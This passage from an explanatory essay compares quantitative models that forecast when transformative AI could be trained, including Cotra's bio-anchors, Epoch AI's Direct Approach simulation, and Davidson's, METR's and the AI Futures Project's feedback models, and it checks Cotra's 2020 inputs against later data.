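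Cotra's method seems the better choice here because the anchors share an estimate of the brain's speed and are closer to rival theories about how training will work than to independent measurements. If they were independent measurements, the narrower answer would be right. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* avoids the problem by giving a range of FLOP for each scenario and no probabilities. This keeps the assumptions visible, but anyone planning around a date must then judge how likely each scenario is.

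### Epoch AI's simulation

Cotra's model varies the requirement and holds the growth rates fixed. The simulation that Epoch AI built for the Direct Approach varies nearly everything. One run of it goes as follows:

1. Draw a training requirement, T, from the Direct Approach's distribution, measured in FLOP with 2023 algorithms.
2. Draw growth rates and limits for spending, algorithms and hardware.
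3. For each year, calculate the investment in the largest training run (I, in dollars), the price-performance of hardware (F, in FLOP per dollar) and the gain from better algorithms (A).
4. Record the first year in which A × I × F is greater than T.

Epoch AI repeats this many times. The probability of TAI by a given year is the share of runs that have crossed by then. The draws come from these ranges, some of which follow from the distributions in Epoch AI's appendix:

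| Input | 80% range |
|---|---|
| Growth in spending on the largest run | 146% to 246% a year |
| Growth of the world economy | 0.4% to 4.75% a year |
| Largest share of world output that one run can cost | 0.0137% to 1.46% |
| Algorithmic progress in computer vision | 0.244 to 0.775 OOM a year |
| Multiplier for progress towards TAI compared with vision | 0.36 to 1.24 |
| Limit on the total gain from algorithms | 2.2 to 12 OOM |
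| Extra hardware gain from specialised chips | 0.04 to 0.25 OOM a year |

Spending and algorithms slow down gradually as they approach their limits. For a projected value *v* and a limit *l*, Epoch AI uses the function

**κ(v, l) = l × (1 − e^(−v/l))**

The function returns almost exactly *v* when *v* is far below the limit, 63% of the limit when *v* equals it, and 95% of the limit when *v* is three times as large. Cotra's spending line, by contrast, grows at full speed in the simple version until it reaches 1% of GDP.

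Price-performance depends partly on how long chips last. Epoch AI assumes that a chip costs $5,000 and that its useful life is 1.2/(r + 0.1) years, where *r* is the yearly growth in chip speed. If chips improve by 30% a year, owners replace them after three years. If chips stop improving, they last twelve. The FLOP a chip performs over its life, divided by its price, gives F, which is about 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2023. (Anyone who reprograms the model should follow the description and not the printed equations. The equation for specialised chips has "max" where a cap needs "min", and the one for chip life has the ratio of two years' speeds where the growth rate belongs. The appendix also still lists older ranges for spending and algorithms.)

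One run uses values near the middle of each range. Spending starts at $61 million in 2023 and roughly triples each year, up to a limit of 0.14% of world output. Algorithms improve by 0.27 orders of magnitude a year and price-performance by a round 0.2. The training requirement is 8 × 10³¹ FLOP, the figure from the worked Direct Approach example after Epoch AI's downward correction.

| Year | I | F | A | A × I × F |
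|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $61 million | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 1 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 2026 | $1.8 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 6.5 | 1.8 × 10²⁸ |
| 2029 | $46 billion | 6.3 × 10¹⁸ | 42 | 1.2 × 10³¹ |
| 2030 | $110 billion | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 78 | 8.7 × 10³¹ |

In this run, the project can first obtain the training compute it needs in 2030. By then, the spending limit has lowered projected spending, which would otherwise have been $164 billion.

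Across all its runs, Epoch AI gets a 10% chance of a crossing by 2025, 50% by 2029 and 90% by 2084. The second gap is 55 years, compared with four for the first, because growth in effective compute slows. In the run above, effective compute grows by almost 1 OOM a year in the 2020s, so a requirement ten times as large delays the crossing by about a year. Once spending and algorithms are near their limits, growth comes only from cheaper hardware and a larger economy, and the same tenfold increase delays the crossing by nearly five years. In 9% of all runs, the requirement is so high that effective compute doesn't reach it this century.

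Epoch AI presents these figures as what the trends imply, not as its staff's overall view. It also notes that models that only extrapolate trends can overstate the chance of very late dates.

### Three medians for one model

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published in April 2026, gives the median of Epoch AI's model as about 2033, four years later than the median on Epoch AI's own page. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* also reported 2033 in May 2024, with a 79% chance of transformative AI by 2100, compared with 91% on Epoch AI's page. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives a still older figure of 2036.

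The most likely explanation is that these are three versions of the settings. Hadshar's inputs match the version from before 31 July 2023, when Epoch AI changed its estimate of algorithmic progress and began correcting for the fact that the Direct Approach gives an upper bound. In October 2023, Epoch AI raised its range for annual growth in spending from 34%–91% to the current 146%–246%. It had previously followed the trend for the very largest training runs, but decided that the trend for all significant runs was a better guide.

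The run above supports this explanation. With spending growth of 63% a year, the middle of the old range, it reaches the required compute in 2033 instead of 2030. That would account for most of the four years between 2029 and 2033, but it isn't proof, because Epoch AI's update log doesn't give the median for each version. If the explanation is right, the difference reflects a choice about which past training runs to extrapolate from, not new evidence about what TAI requires.

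Convergence Analysis started from the version with a 2033 median and tested how much the date depends on the compute requirement. Raising k-performance tenfold, so that a model has to fool its judge for about ten papers instead of one, moved the median to 2057. By the scaling law, that change raises the requirement by about 6.5 OOM, or 4.6 after Epoch AI's correction. Growth of 4.6 OOM over the 24 years between the two medians averages 0.19 OOM a year, about the pace of hardware alone, so the limits on spending and algorithms must account for much of the delay. Assuming that human judges are only two to five times slower than an ideal one moved the median to 2076.

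The forecast also depends on the scaling law. In 2024, Epoch AI reconstructed data from a graph in Hoffmann's paper and found that the published formula didn't fit it well. When Convergence Analysis put the refitted formula into Epoch AI's code, the median moved from 2054 to 2044. That code uses somewhat different assumptions from the published simulation, so the ten-year shift is more informative than either date.

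### How much uncertainty a fixed rate hides

Barnett objected that Cotra's single values for growth made her spread of dates too narrow. A standard approximation gives an idea of how much too narrow. Let G be the gap in OOM and *v* the rate at which it closes, and let s_G and s_v be their standard deviations. If the errors are independent, and no limits get in the way, the standard deviation of the crossing date is about

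**√[(s_G / v)² + (G × s_v / v²)²]**

For the medium-horizon crossing, G is 7.1 and *v* is 0.42. Suppose the requirement is uncertain by 3 OOM and the closing rate by 0.1 OOM a year, both illustrative figures. The uncertain requirement alone gives a standard deviation of 7.1 years. Adding the uncertain rate raises it by only about 15%, to 8.2 years, because most of the uncertainty comes from the requirement.

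If the forecaster knew the requirement to within 1 OOM, assuming a fixed rate would understate the uncertainty much more, giving a standard deviation of 2.4 years instead of 4.7. Barnett's objection is therefore right, but it has a fairly small effect on Cotra's model, at least for dates near the middle of the distribution. It would matter more for a model with a more precise estimate of the requirement.

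Epoch AI's simulation draws each rate from its distribution separately, so a low draw for algorithms often partly cancels a high draw for spending. If the rates tend to rise and fall together, the date is more uncertain. Suppose the rates for spending, hardware and algorithms each have a standard deviation of 0.06 orders of magnitude a year. The standard deviation of their total is 0.10 if they are independent, which adds about four years of uncertainty to the medium-horizon date, and 0.18 if they always move together, which adds about seven.

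The inputs could be positively or negatively correlated. A commercial boom would raise spending on chips and attract researchers who improve algorithms. But some participants in a forecasting tournament that Hadshar analysed expected a shortage of compute to make efficiency more important, in which case slow growth in one input would speed up growth in another. The net effect isn't obvious, so a forecaster could reasonably run the simulation both ways.

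The requirement is also linked to algorithmic progress. *Simplified bio-anchors* leaves out algorithmic progress on the grounds that it cancels against the allowance for algorithms being worse than nature's. It argues that if developers need twenty years and six orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress to reach the required compute, their algorithms will hardly still be much worse than a brain's. The two seem unlikely to cancel exactly, but the general point is sound, and Cotra partly allows for it by setting higher limits on progress for the more demanding anchors. Epoch AI samples the limit on algorithmic progress independently of the requirement, which probably makes the late tail of its forecast too long.

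Forecasters also differ in how they treat the chance that TAI never arrives. Until January 2024, Epoch AI scaled the curves in its charts so that TAI was certain to arrive by 2100. Scaling Cotra's distribution the same way would mean dividing it by 0.78, the probability it gives to TAI by 2100. Without changing any input, this would move the median about six years earlier, to around 2046, when her original curve reaches 39%.

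### Compute levels already reached

Any wide distribution for the training compute that TAI requires gives some probability to amounts below what developers have already used without producing TAI. Both Cotra and Epoch AI therefore lower the probability of those amounts and raise the remaining probabilities in proportion.

Deleting everything below the largest run would be too harsh, because a developer can have enough compute and still need time to find the right method. Epoch AI treats the arrival of TAI as a random event that becomes more likely as compute grows. If the requirement is T and developers are training with C FLOP, the expected number of arrivals per year is (C/T)^0.3. When C equals T, that is one a year. The chance of seeing no TAI over several periods, each lasting yᵢ years with runs of size Cᵢ, is then

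**exp(−Σ yᵢ × (Cᵢ/T)^0.3)**

Epoch AI uses eight years at 10¹⁷ FLOP, two years at 10²³ and one year at 10²⁵. For a requirement of 10²⁵ FLOP, the three terms are 0.03, 0.50 and 1, which add up to 1.53. The chance of having seen no transformative AI so far is then e^(−1.53), or 22%, so this requirement keeps 22% of its original weight. The last column of the next table adds Grok 4's run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the 17 months since its release.

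| Requirement (FLOP) | Weight kept, Epoch AI's record | Weight kept, with Grok 4 added |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 0.2% | Almost none |
| 10²⁴ | 5% | Almost none |
| 10²⁵ | 22% | 0.2% |
| 10²⁷ | 68% | 22% |
| 10³⁰ | 95% | 82% |
| 10³⁵ | Over 99% | 99% |

The added column counts only physical compute. Algorithms have improved since 2023, so Grok 4's training run was equivalent to a larger run using 2023 algorithms, and the low requirements should lose even more probability.

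Epoch AI says the exponent of 0.3 only determines how smooth the update is, but that smoothness affects how much weight each requirement keeps. Using Epoch AI's record, an exponent of 1 would leave a requirement of 10²⁷ with 99% of its weight instead of 68%, and one of 10²⁴ with practically none. Using the lower exponent means assuming that TAI could arrive with much less compute than the nominal requirement, and could also fail to arrive for some time with much more.

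After this update, it is hard to get a very early date by changing the assumptions. When Convergence Analysis tried lower requirements in Epoch AI's model, the earliest median it could get was 2025. The update barely changes the late tail, because the fact that a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP didn't transform the economy is almost no evidence about whether 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough.

Time that passes without TAI has a similar effect on the final distribution. Epoch AI's model gave a 10% chance of TAI by 2025. Removing that 10% and rescaling the rest moves the median to the year the original curve reaches 55%, which is only one year later, 2030 instead of 2029.

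### Trying other people's inputs

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a test of how much these models' results depend on who chooses the inputs. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-term questions) and 89 experts forecast many questions about catastrophic risks. Some of the questions were close to Cotra's inputs. Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model and kept Cotra's training requirement, which no tournament question covered.

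| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for the requirement to halve | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The superforecasters' median inputs gave about a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and 60% by 2100, compared with Cotra's 46% and 78%. The ends of a 90% interval around those medians gave between 7% and 32% by 2050. Hadshar found that the slower growth in spending made the most difference.

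With Cotra's inputs, available compute reaches the medium-horizon anchor's requirement in 2045. Replacing only her 2025 level of available compute with the superforecasters' moves that year to 2050, replacing only her growth rates moves it to 2070, and replacing both moves it to 2081. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but this barely moves the year earlier. Hadshar kept Cotra's limit of 3 orders of magnitude on that progress, and under either forecast algorithms reach the limit long before available compute meets the requirement.

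The comparison is not entirely fair to the superforecasters. They forecast the retail price of computing, whereas Cotra allowed for bulk discounts and for chips designed for AI. The tournament's question about algorithms concerned image recognition, where progress is probably easier than on a general-purpose model. Still, the superforecasters' figure for the largest training run was probably too low when they gave it, although OpenAI's spending on GPT-4 was unclear at the time. In 2023, after the tournament had closed, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 had cost about $50 million to train in August 2022.

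Hadshar ran the same test on Epoch AI's model. The superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, compared with the 34% to 91% that Epoch AI then used. Their inputs moved the model's median from 2036 to 2065, whereas the experts' inputs moved it only to 2052.

The disagreement was larger when the organisers asked the superforecasters about TAI directly. Their median answer was a 3.75% chance by 2070, whereas their inputs gave about 35% in Cotra's model and 53% in Epoch AI's. The experts' direct answer was higher, at 16%, but still far below the 65% that their inputs gave in Epoch AI's model.

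Some of this gap comes from the definition of transformative AI. The survey counted AI as transformative if world output in some year was more than 15% above its previous peak. This requires less growth than the tenfold acceleration Cotra described to Filan, but the growth has to happen, while her model estimates only whether a project could afford the training. When the question was about AI that could cheaply replace human labour, or bring about a change as profound, the superforecasters gave 13% by 2070, still little more than a third of the probability that Cotra's model produces from their inputs.

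Their answers were also not very consistent. They gave a 3.75% chance of growth above 15% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, though the chance can't be lower for the later date. About 26% put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 at one half or more, yet 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. The second digit of such small probabilities for distant events shouldn't carry much weight.

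Even so, rounding errors are too small to explain the gap between 35% and 4%. Hadshar thinks it unlikely that the superforecasters would accept the model's assumptions, including the training requirement it borrows from Cotra. Someone who gave the model an 11% chance of being right, and who believed that TAI could arrive by 2070 only if it was right, would put the probability of TAI by then at about 3.75%. That is very little trust in the model, and the superforecasters' record on short-term questions is not much evidence that so little was justified.

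A forecaster with doubts of this kind can account for them explicitly by averaging the model with others. In a 2023 review, Epoch AI asked its staff how much they trusted five models of AI timelines. They gave Cotra's model half of the total weight. Most of the rest went to models that don't use compute requirements, such as one by Tom Davidson that estimates the chance of success from how long researchers have tried and failed. The weighted average gave a 27% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median of 2089, compared with 47% and 2052 for Cotra's model alone.

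## When AI changes the speed of its own inputs

The crossing formula takes the rate of algorithmic progress, *a*, and the growth rate of available compute, *g*, as given, but both depend partly on AI. A system that can write code and help design chips speeds up the research that lowers the compute requirement, and the money it earns can pay for larger training runs. The two rates also depend on each other, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms.

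Even a late speed-up can move the date a lot. In the first worked example, an 8 OOM gap closed in ten years at 0.8 OOM a year. If AI's help makes the last 4 OOM close 2.5 times as fast, they take two years instead of five, and the whole gap closes in seven years.

### Davidson's effective FLOP gap

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, keeps Cotra's approach to the training requirement but adds a lower threshold, at which AI could readily perform 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that companies could profitably rearrange their work around the AI within a year. The effective FLOP gap is the ratio between the effective compute needed to train AI that could readily perform all cognitive tasks and the effective compute needed to reach the lower threshold. With 2020 algorithms, his best guesses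 are 10³⁶ FLOP for all tasks and 10³² FLOP for 20% of them, a gap of four orders of magnitude.

There is little evidence for how much more compute it takes to train AI that can do all tasks than AI that can do a fifth of them. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cover the gap, which suggests 5 orders of magnitude (OOM). Comparing brain sizes gives a smaller estimate. A 10% larger brain is associated with about five more IQ points, so a brain ten times as large would, "extrapolating heroically", add 120. That seems enough to cover the gap, and training a model ten times as large might take 100 times the compute, or 2 OOM. But the gap exceeds 5 OOM if AI can learn a fifth of tasks from training signals that arrive within seconds and needs signals that take a month for the rest. Davidson considers anything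 from 1 to 8 OOM plausible.

### How partial automation feeds back

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model simulates the world in small time steps. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, its core is three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and the work of AI. A time step goes roughly like this:

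1. Multiply software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending on the largest training run to get that run's effective compute.
2. Look up the share of tasks that AI trained with this much effective compute can perform.
3. Add the AI's work to people's work in the economy and in both kinds of research.
4. Convert the research into better hardware and software, and the larger economy into more money for training.

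If AI takes over a share *x* of the tasks, the people who used to do them can move to the rest, which raises output by a factor of 1/(1 − *x*). AI can also do far more of the automated work than people did, but the tasks left to people limit how much this helps. Davidson guesses that the largest possible gain is a factor of 1/(1 − *x*)³.

| Share of tasks automated | Smallest gain in output | Largest gain in output |
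|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25-fold | 2-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| 75% | 4-fold | 64-fold |

The same reasoning applies to research, although software research also needs compute for experiments, which can become a bottleneck.

Another input to the model is the returns to research, meaning how much progress a given amount of research produces, which Davidson fitted to past data. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has come with about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, and each doubling for software research has come with about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Cumulative spending responds slowly to a bigger annual budget. If annual growth in hardware research spending jumps from 5% to 17%, cumulative spending takes about eight years to start growing faster than 10% a year.

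In Davidson's model, investment accelerates when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, a point he calls "wake up". The largest training run then takes a rapidly growing share of the world's AI chips until that share reaches a cap. Davidson describes the share as tripling each year, but he enters a continuous growth rate of 72%, which amounts to doubling each year. World spending on chips also grows, doubling about every three years. Spending on one run can keep doubling every three years until it reaches 1% of world output, a higher ceiling than Cotra's.

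A simple calculation that leaves out AI automation gives about eight years to cross the 4 OOM gap. The full model gives 12 years without automation, because it includes more bottlenecks, and five years with automation. The 2.5-fold speed-up in the example above comes from comparing the full model's two figures.

### How far the loop moves the date

Davidson compared his model's dates with Cotra's for three training requirements:

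| Requirement with 2020 algorithms | Effective FLOP gap | Cotra's method | Full Takeoff Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ FLOP | 3 OOM | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 4 OOM | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ FLOP | 6 OOM | 2062 | 2050 |

Davidson attributes about six years of the difference to AI speeding up research and growth, and about two to faster growth in spending. Other parts of the model push the date later. The feedback matters most when the compute requirement is high, because useful but limited AI then has more time to speed up research and growth. The table also understates the shift, because Cotra's dates are for transformative AI, while Davidson's are for AI that could replace all cognitive labour, which is harder to achieve.

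Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs and got a median date of 2043, compared with 2053 for his version of Cotra's forecast. He took the training requirements from Cotra's distribution, but raised them by a factor of 10 to fit the harder milestone and lowered from 10% to 4% the chance that even evolution's compute would be too little. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 2045, and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives 2040 for Davidson's own settings. The medians presumably differ because they come from different versions or settings, so the result is only precise enough to support "the early 2040s". According to AI Futures Project, updating the model for faster growth in compute and algorithms moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

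With the requirement for full automation held fixed, a wider gap between the compute needed to automate a fifth of tasks and all tasks counterintuitively makes full automation come sooner, because AI that can do a fifth of tasks arrives earlier and has longer to speed up research. This reasoning is sound, but the model's code exaggerates the effect. The code sets the threshold for automating 5% of tasks below the threshold for all tasks by 9.5/7 of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude. With Davidson's best guesses, the 5% threshold is about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need 10³⁹ FLOP but still thinks a fifth of tasks need 10³², the gap becomes 7 orders of magnitude and the 5% threshold falls to 3 × 10²⁹. A higher estimate for the hardest tasks shouldn't lower the estimate for the easiest ones, but in the model it does, and it also brings the investment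 boom forward.

GATE, Epoch AI's economic model, has a similar loop. As AI Futures Project describes it, GATE also starts from a Cotra-style requirement and a gap between 20% and 100% automation. The amount of research done depends on the share of tasks AI can do and the compute available for experiments and for running AI workers. That research raises software efficiency, which raises effective compute and allows more automation. GATE also models AI's effects on the wider economy, which feed back into AI progress. With its median settings, the model reaches AGI in 2034.

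### METR's simpler model

Models like these have so many inputs that it can be hard to tell which ones produce the date. Thomas Kwa's model at METR has eight, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and consists of two equations:

**S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)**

**f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))**

S is software efficiency and S′ is how fast it rises. L is human research labour, C is compute and *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The first equation assumes that people work only on the remaining tasks and never have to wait for AI, so automating 90% of the tasks makes each researcher ten times as productive. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. In the second equation, σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses for time horizons. E is the effective compute at which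 AI can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how fast the share rises after that.

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency, January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Share of tasks automated, January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| 1/v (slowness of automation) | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β (how fast improvements get harder to find) | 0.3 to 1 |
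| Human labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then 2-fold, slowing to 1.25-fold by 2058 |

Kwa's note gives the median date for 99% automation as "late 2032" in one place and "mid-2032" in another. The date depends most on β and 1/v. Higher values of either delay it, but only large increases delay it much. Setting β to 0.9 moves the median only to 2034. Changing 1/v alone would push the median past 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% automation took more than 37 times as much effective compute.

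Automation itself has little effect on the date. With the middle of each range, the equations give 99% automation in early 2033. If researchers got no extra help from AI after January 2026, the date would be only about eight months later. The effect is small because labour's share, α, is only about 0.21 in this middle case. At that value, raising automation from 37.5% to 90% makes each researcher more than six times as productive but speeds up software progress by less than half. Growth in compute has a larger effect, and its slowdown in 2029 delays the date by more than automation brings it forward.

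The model also rules out runaway software progress. A tenfold gain in efficiency makes further progress harder by a factor of 10^β, while the extra automation it allows speeds progress up by a factor of at most 10^(αv). Within Kwa's ranges, αv is never above 0.23 and β is never below 0.3, so the first effect is always larger. He deliberately chose conservative assumptions, and most of his simulations still produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. The model is therefore useful for estimating how soon AI research could be almost fully automated without a software explosion, but not for predicting whether one will happen.

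### Coding and research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model allows for that explosion by dividing research into two skills, coding and research taste. Coding lets a project run experiments faster, while research taste is the ability to choose a direction, pick good experiments and learn from the results. The model first estimates when the automated coder will arrive, then when AI's research taste will match that of the best human researcher, a milestone called the superhuman AI researcher. From then on, AI improves itself without human help.

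Each additional coder helps less, because a project has limited compute for experiments. Better research taste gets more out of each experiment, so it can keep speeding up research after adding coders no longer does. Progress then accelerates on its own if taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. AI Futures Project calls the fastest case a "taste-only singularity", in which each doubling of capability comes sooner than the last with no additional compute. In other simulations, the acceleration stops, and superintelligence does not arrive until the project has more chips.

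The group's dates have changed a lot in a year. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's median for the automated coder was mid-2032, which included about a year and a half he had added to the model's result to allow for possible mistakes and data shortages. In April 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount.

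In August the AI Futures Project stopped relying on time horizons alone and added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift is currently 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would bring uplift to 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the method predicts an automated coder in May 2028.

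The result depends heavily on the starting value, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, while Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of an earlier METR study, as roughly a lower bound. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives the spring of 2030. Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that time horizons, uplift and company revenue all gave him similar dates. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledges its members may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views.

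The latest forecast is much earlier. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, gave only a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029. The forecasts changed mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters take this to mean that AI had sped up progress about 1.7-fold.

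METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. Splitting those figures in the same way gives an AI contribution between 1.2-fold and 2.4-fold. Kwa's model, with middle values, gives roughly the low end of that range for late 2026. If the true figure is 1.7, the same values would imply that AI already does more than 90% of AI research tasks, which is hard to believe. Either the estimate is too high or human and AI labour matter more than Kwa assumed. The forecasters published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would change the conclusion. The shift of more than a year deserves some caution because it rests largely on one estimate for one company, but the speed-up is the first large effect of this loop that anyone has reported from inside a leading developer.

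### When slower compute growth slows algorithms too

Everything so far has assumed that chips keep coming. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker argue that a slowdown in compute would do double damage, because developers use chips for experiments as well as for training. They assume that algorithmic efficiency, A, improves according to

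**dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ**

where E is now the compute used for experiments and λ is how much extra experiments help. As before, β makes improvements harder to find as algorithms get better. When E grows at a steady rate, A soon settles into growing at λ/β times that rate. The paper cites an estimate of about 0.95 for this ratio at OpenAI, so algorithms would improve almost as fast as experimental compute grows.

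In the crossing formula, this ties *a* to *g*. Suppose *g* is 0.5 OOM a year, which makes *a* 0.475, and the gap is 8 OOM. If *g* halves after five years, *a* soon halves too, and the gap takes about 11.4 years to close. A forecaster who halved *g* but kept *a* at 0.475 would expect it to take 9.3 years.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker argue that growth in METR's time horizons would slow in proportion to growth in compute. This requires the horizon to be a power of effective compute. To test that relationship, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where compute varies but the algorithms stay nearly the same. On a logarithmic chart, horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. They consider this consistent with the theory but not decisive.

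A second projection uses OpenAI's forecast of its own spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In this projection, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, a delay of four years. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because AI reaches that milestone later and more of the remaining progress has to happen after the slowdown. If the levelling off in the test is real, the delays are longer. For a one-week horizon at 50% reliability, for example, the delay grows from two years to seven.

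The proportionality between horizon growth and compute growth looks less secure than it did when the paper came out. It is based on time horizons and compute both having grown at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. *METR Time Horizons* reports that horizons have grown twice as fast since 2024, measured in orders of magnitude, while compute growth has not doubled. A forecast that used only the recent ratio of horizon growth to compute growth would give earlier dates, even with the same slowdown in compute.

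### Whether software can improve without more chips

The paper also assumes that experimental compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers keep making better AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips. The paper acknowledges this and limits its forecast to the period before any such process begins.

Davidson thinks a software-only singularity is more likely than not once AI can do all the research. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If labour is the only input that matters, progress accelerates when doubling the total research ever done more than doubles efficiency. Davidson estimates that doubling the research doubles efficiency 1.25 times, slightly more than the one doubling required. He expects the first AGIs to raise the mental labour going into software research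 more than tenfold, and efficiency to then double in a month or less.

The need to run experiments could reverse this conclusion. In an appendix, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* adds human labour to the equation with a weight of about 0.67, against 0.33 for compute. Multiplying Davidson's ratio of 1.25 by 0.67 gives 0.84, which is below one, so each doubling would take longer than the last. The paper's own ratio of 0.95 gives 0.64. Davidson acknowledges that experiments, or the need to repeat training runs that last months, might slow software progress. In August, AI Futures Project changed its model to include the training needed to put software improvements into use, which made very fast acceleration less likely.

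The weight on labour could also rise. Lifland expects that a project with vast amounts of AI labour would choose research that needs fewer experiments, and better research taste would get more from each experiment. A fixed weight estimated from how people have worked so far doesn't account for either effect.

Even without a singularity, AI labour could outweigh a slowdown in compute. If human staff grow 1.6-fold a year, as at OpenAI, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, according to the paper's appendix, so hiring offsets little of the slowdown. But automation could make research labour grow much faster than hiring does. With the appendix's weights, if compute has been growing threefold a year, effective compute grows by 0.76 orders of magnitude a year. If compute growth then halves while AI makes research labour grow tenfold a year, effective compute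 eventually grows by 0.95 orders of magnitude a year, faster than before the slowdown. It would keep that pace only while research labour kept growing tenfold a year, and AI labour also needs chips.

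## Checking the method against what happened

Nobody can check Cotra's crossing year until somebody trains a transformative model, but six years of data are now available on her inputs. Most of the observed figures below come from Epoch AI.

| Input | Cotra's forecast in 2020 | Observed by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run in 2025 | $1 billion | About $400 million |
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | About 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
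| Compute of the largest run in 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Growth in the cost of the largest run | 4-fold a year to 2025, then 1.3-fold | 3.5-fold a year |
| Growth in FLOP per dollar | 1.32-fold a year | 1.49-fold a year since 2023 |
| Growth in the length of runs | Not modelled | 1.4-fold a year |
| Fall in the requirement from better algorithms | 1.2- to 1.4-fold a year | About 3-fold a year, disputed |

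Up to 2025, the compute forecast was very accurate. It had the largest training run growing 5.3-fold a year, as budgets quadrupled and chips slowly improved, and Epoch AI measures fivefold annual growth since 2020. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did much worse. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) recalls that they expected the largest run to cost $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. The most expensive known run had passed the 2050 figure by 2025.

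Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also finds that Cotra's estimates of spending and price-performance were close. It lists run length as something she left out. She did leave it out, but this probably didn't make her forecast less accurate, because she priced runs at a rental rate and her spending figures therefore already include the cost of longer runs.

The review's main finding is that Cotra badly underestimated algorithmic progress, assuming about 30% a year when the observed rate was 200%. The 30% fairly summarizes her halving times, which imply 22% to 41% a year. The 200% is Epoch AI's estimate of threefold progress a year, and Anson Ho's interval for the true rate runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Even 1.5-fold, or 50% a year, is faster than anything Cotra assumed, so her rate was very likely too low, but the size of the error is unknown.

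### Two figures for the old growth rate

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it grew 10.7-fold. But 3.6 is also his figure for the observed growth in physical compute, which he multiplies by 3.0 for algorithmic progress to get 10.7. John Crox, whose 2025 update of Davidson's model supplied the review's numbers, puts the old model's growth at about 2.5-fold a year.

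Cotra's own inputs settle this. From 2025, spending and price-performance each grow 1.32-fold a year in her model, and algorithms improve 1.41-fold for the medium-horizon anchor:

1.32 × 1.32 × 1.41 ≈ 2.5

The anchors with slower algorithmic progress give 2.1 or 2.2. So 2.5 is the right number for her forecast of the years after 2025, and 3.6 looks like a mistake.

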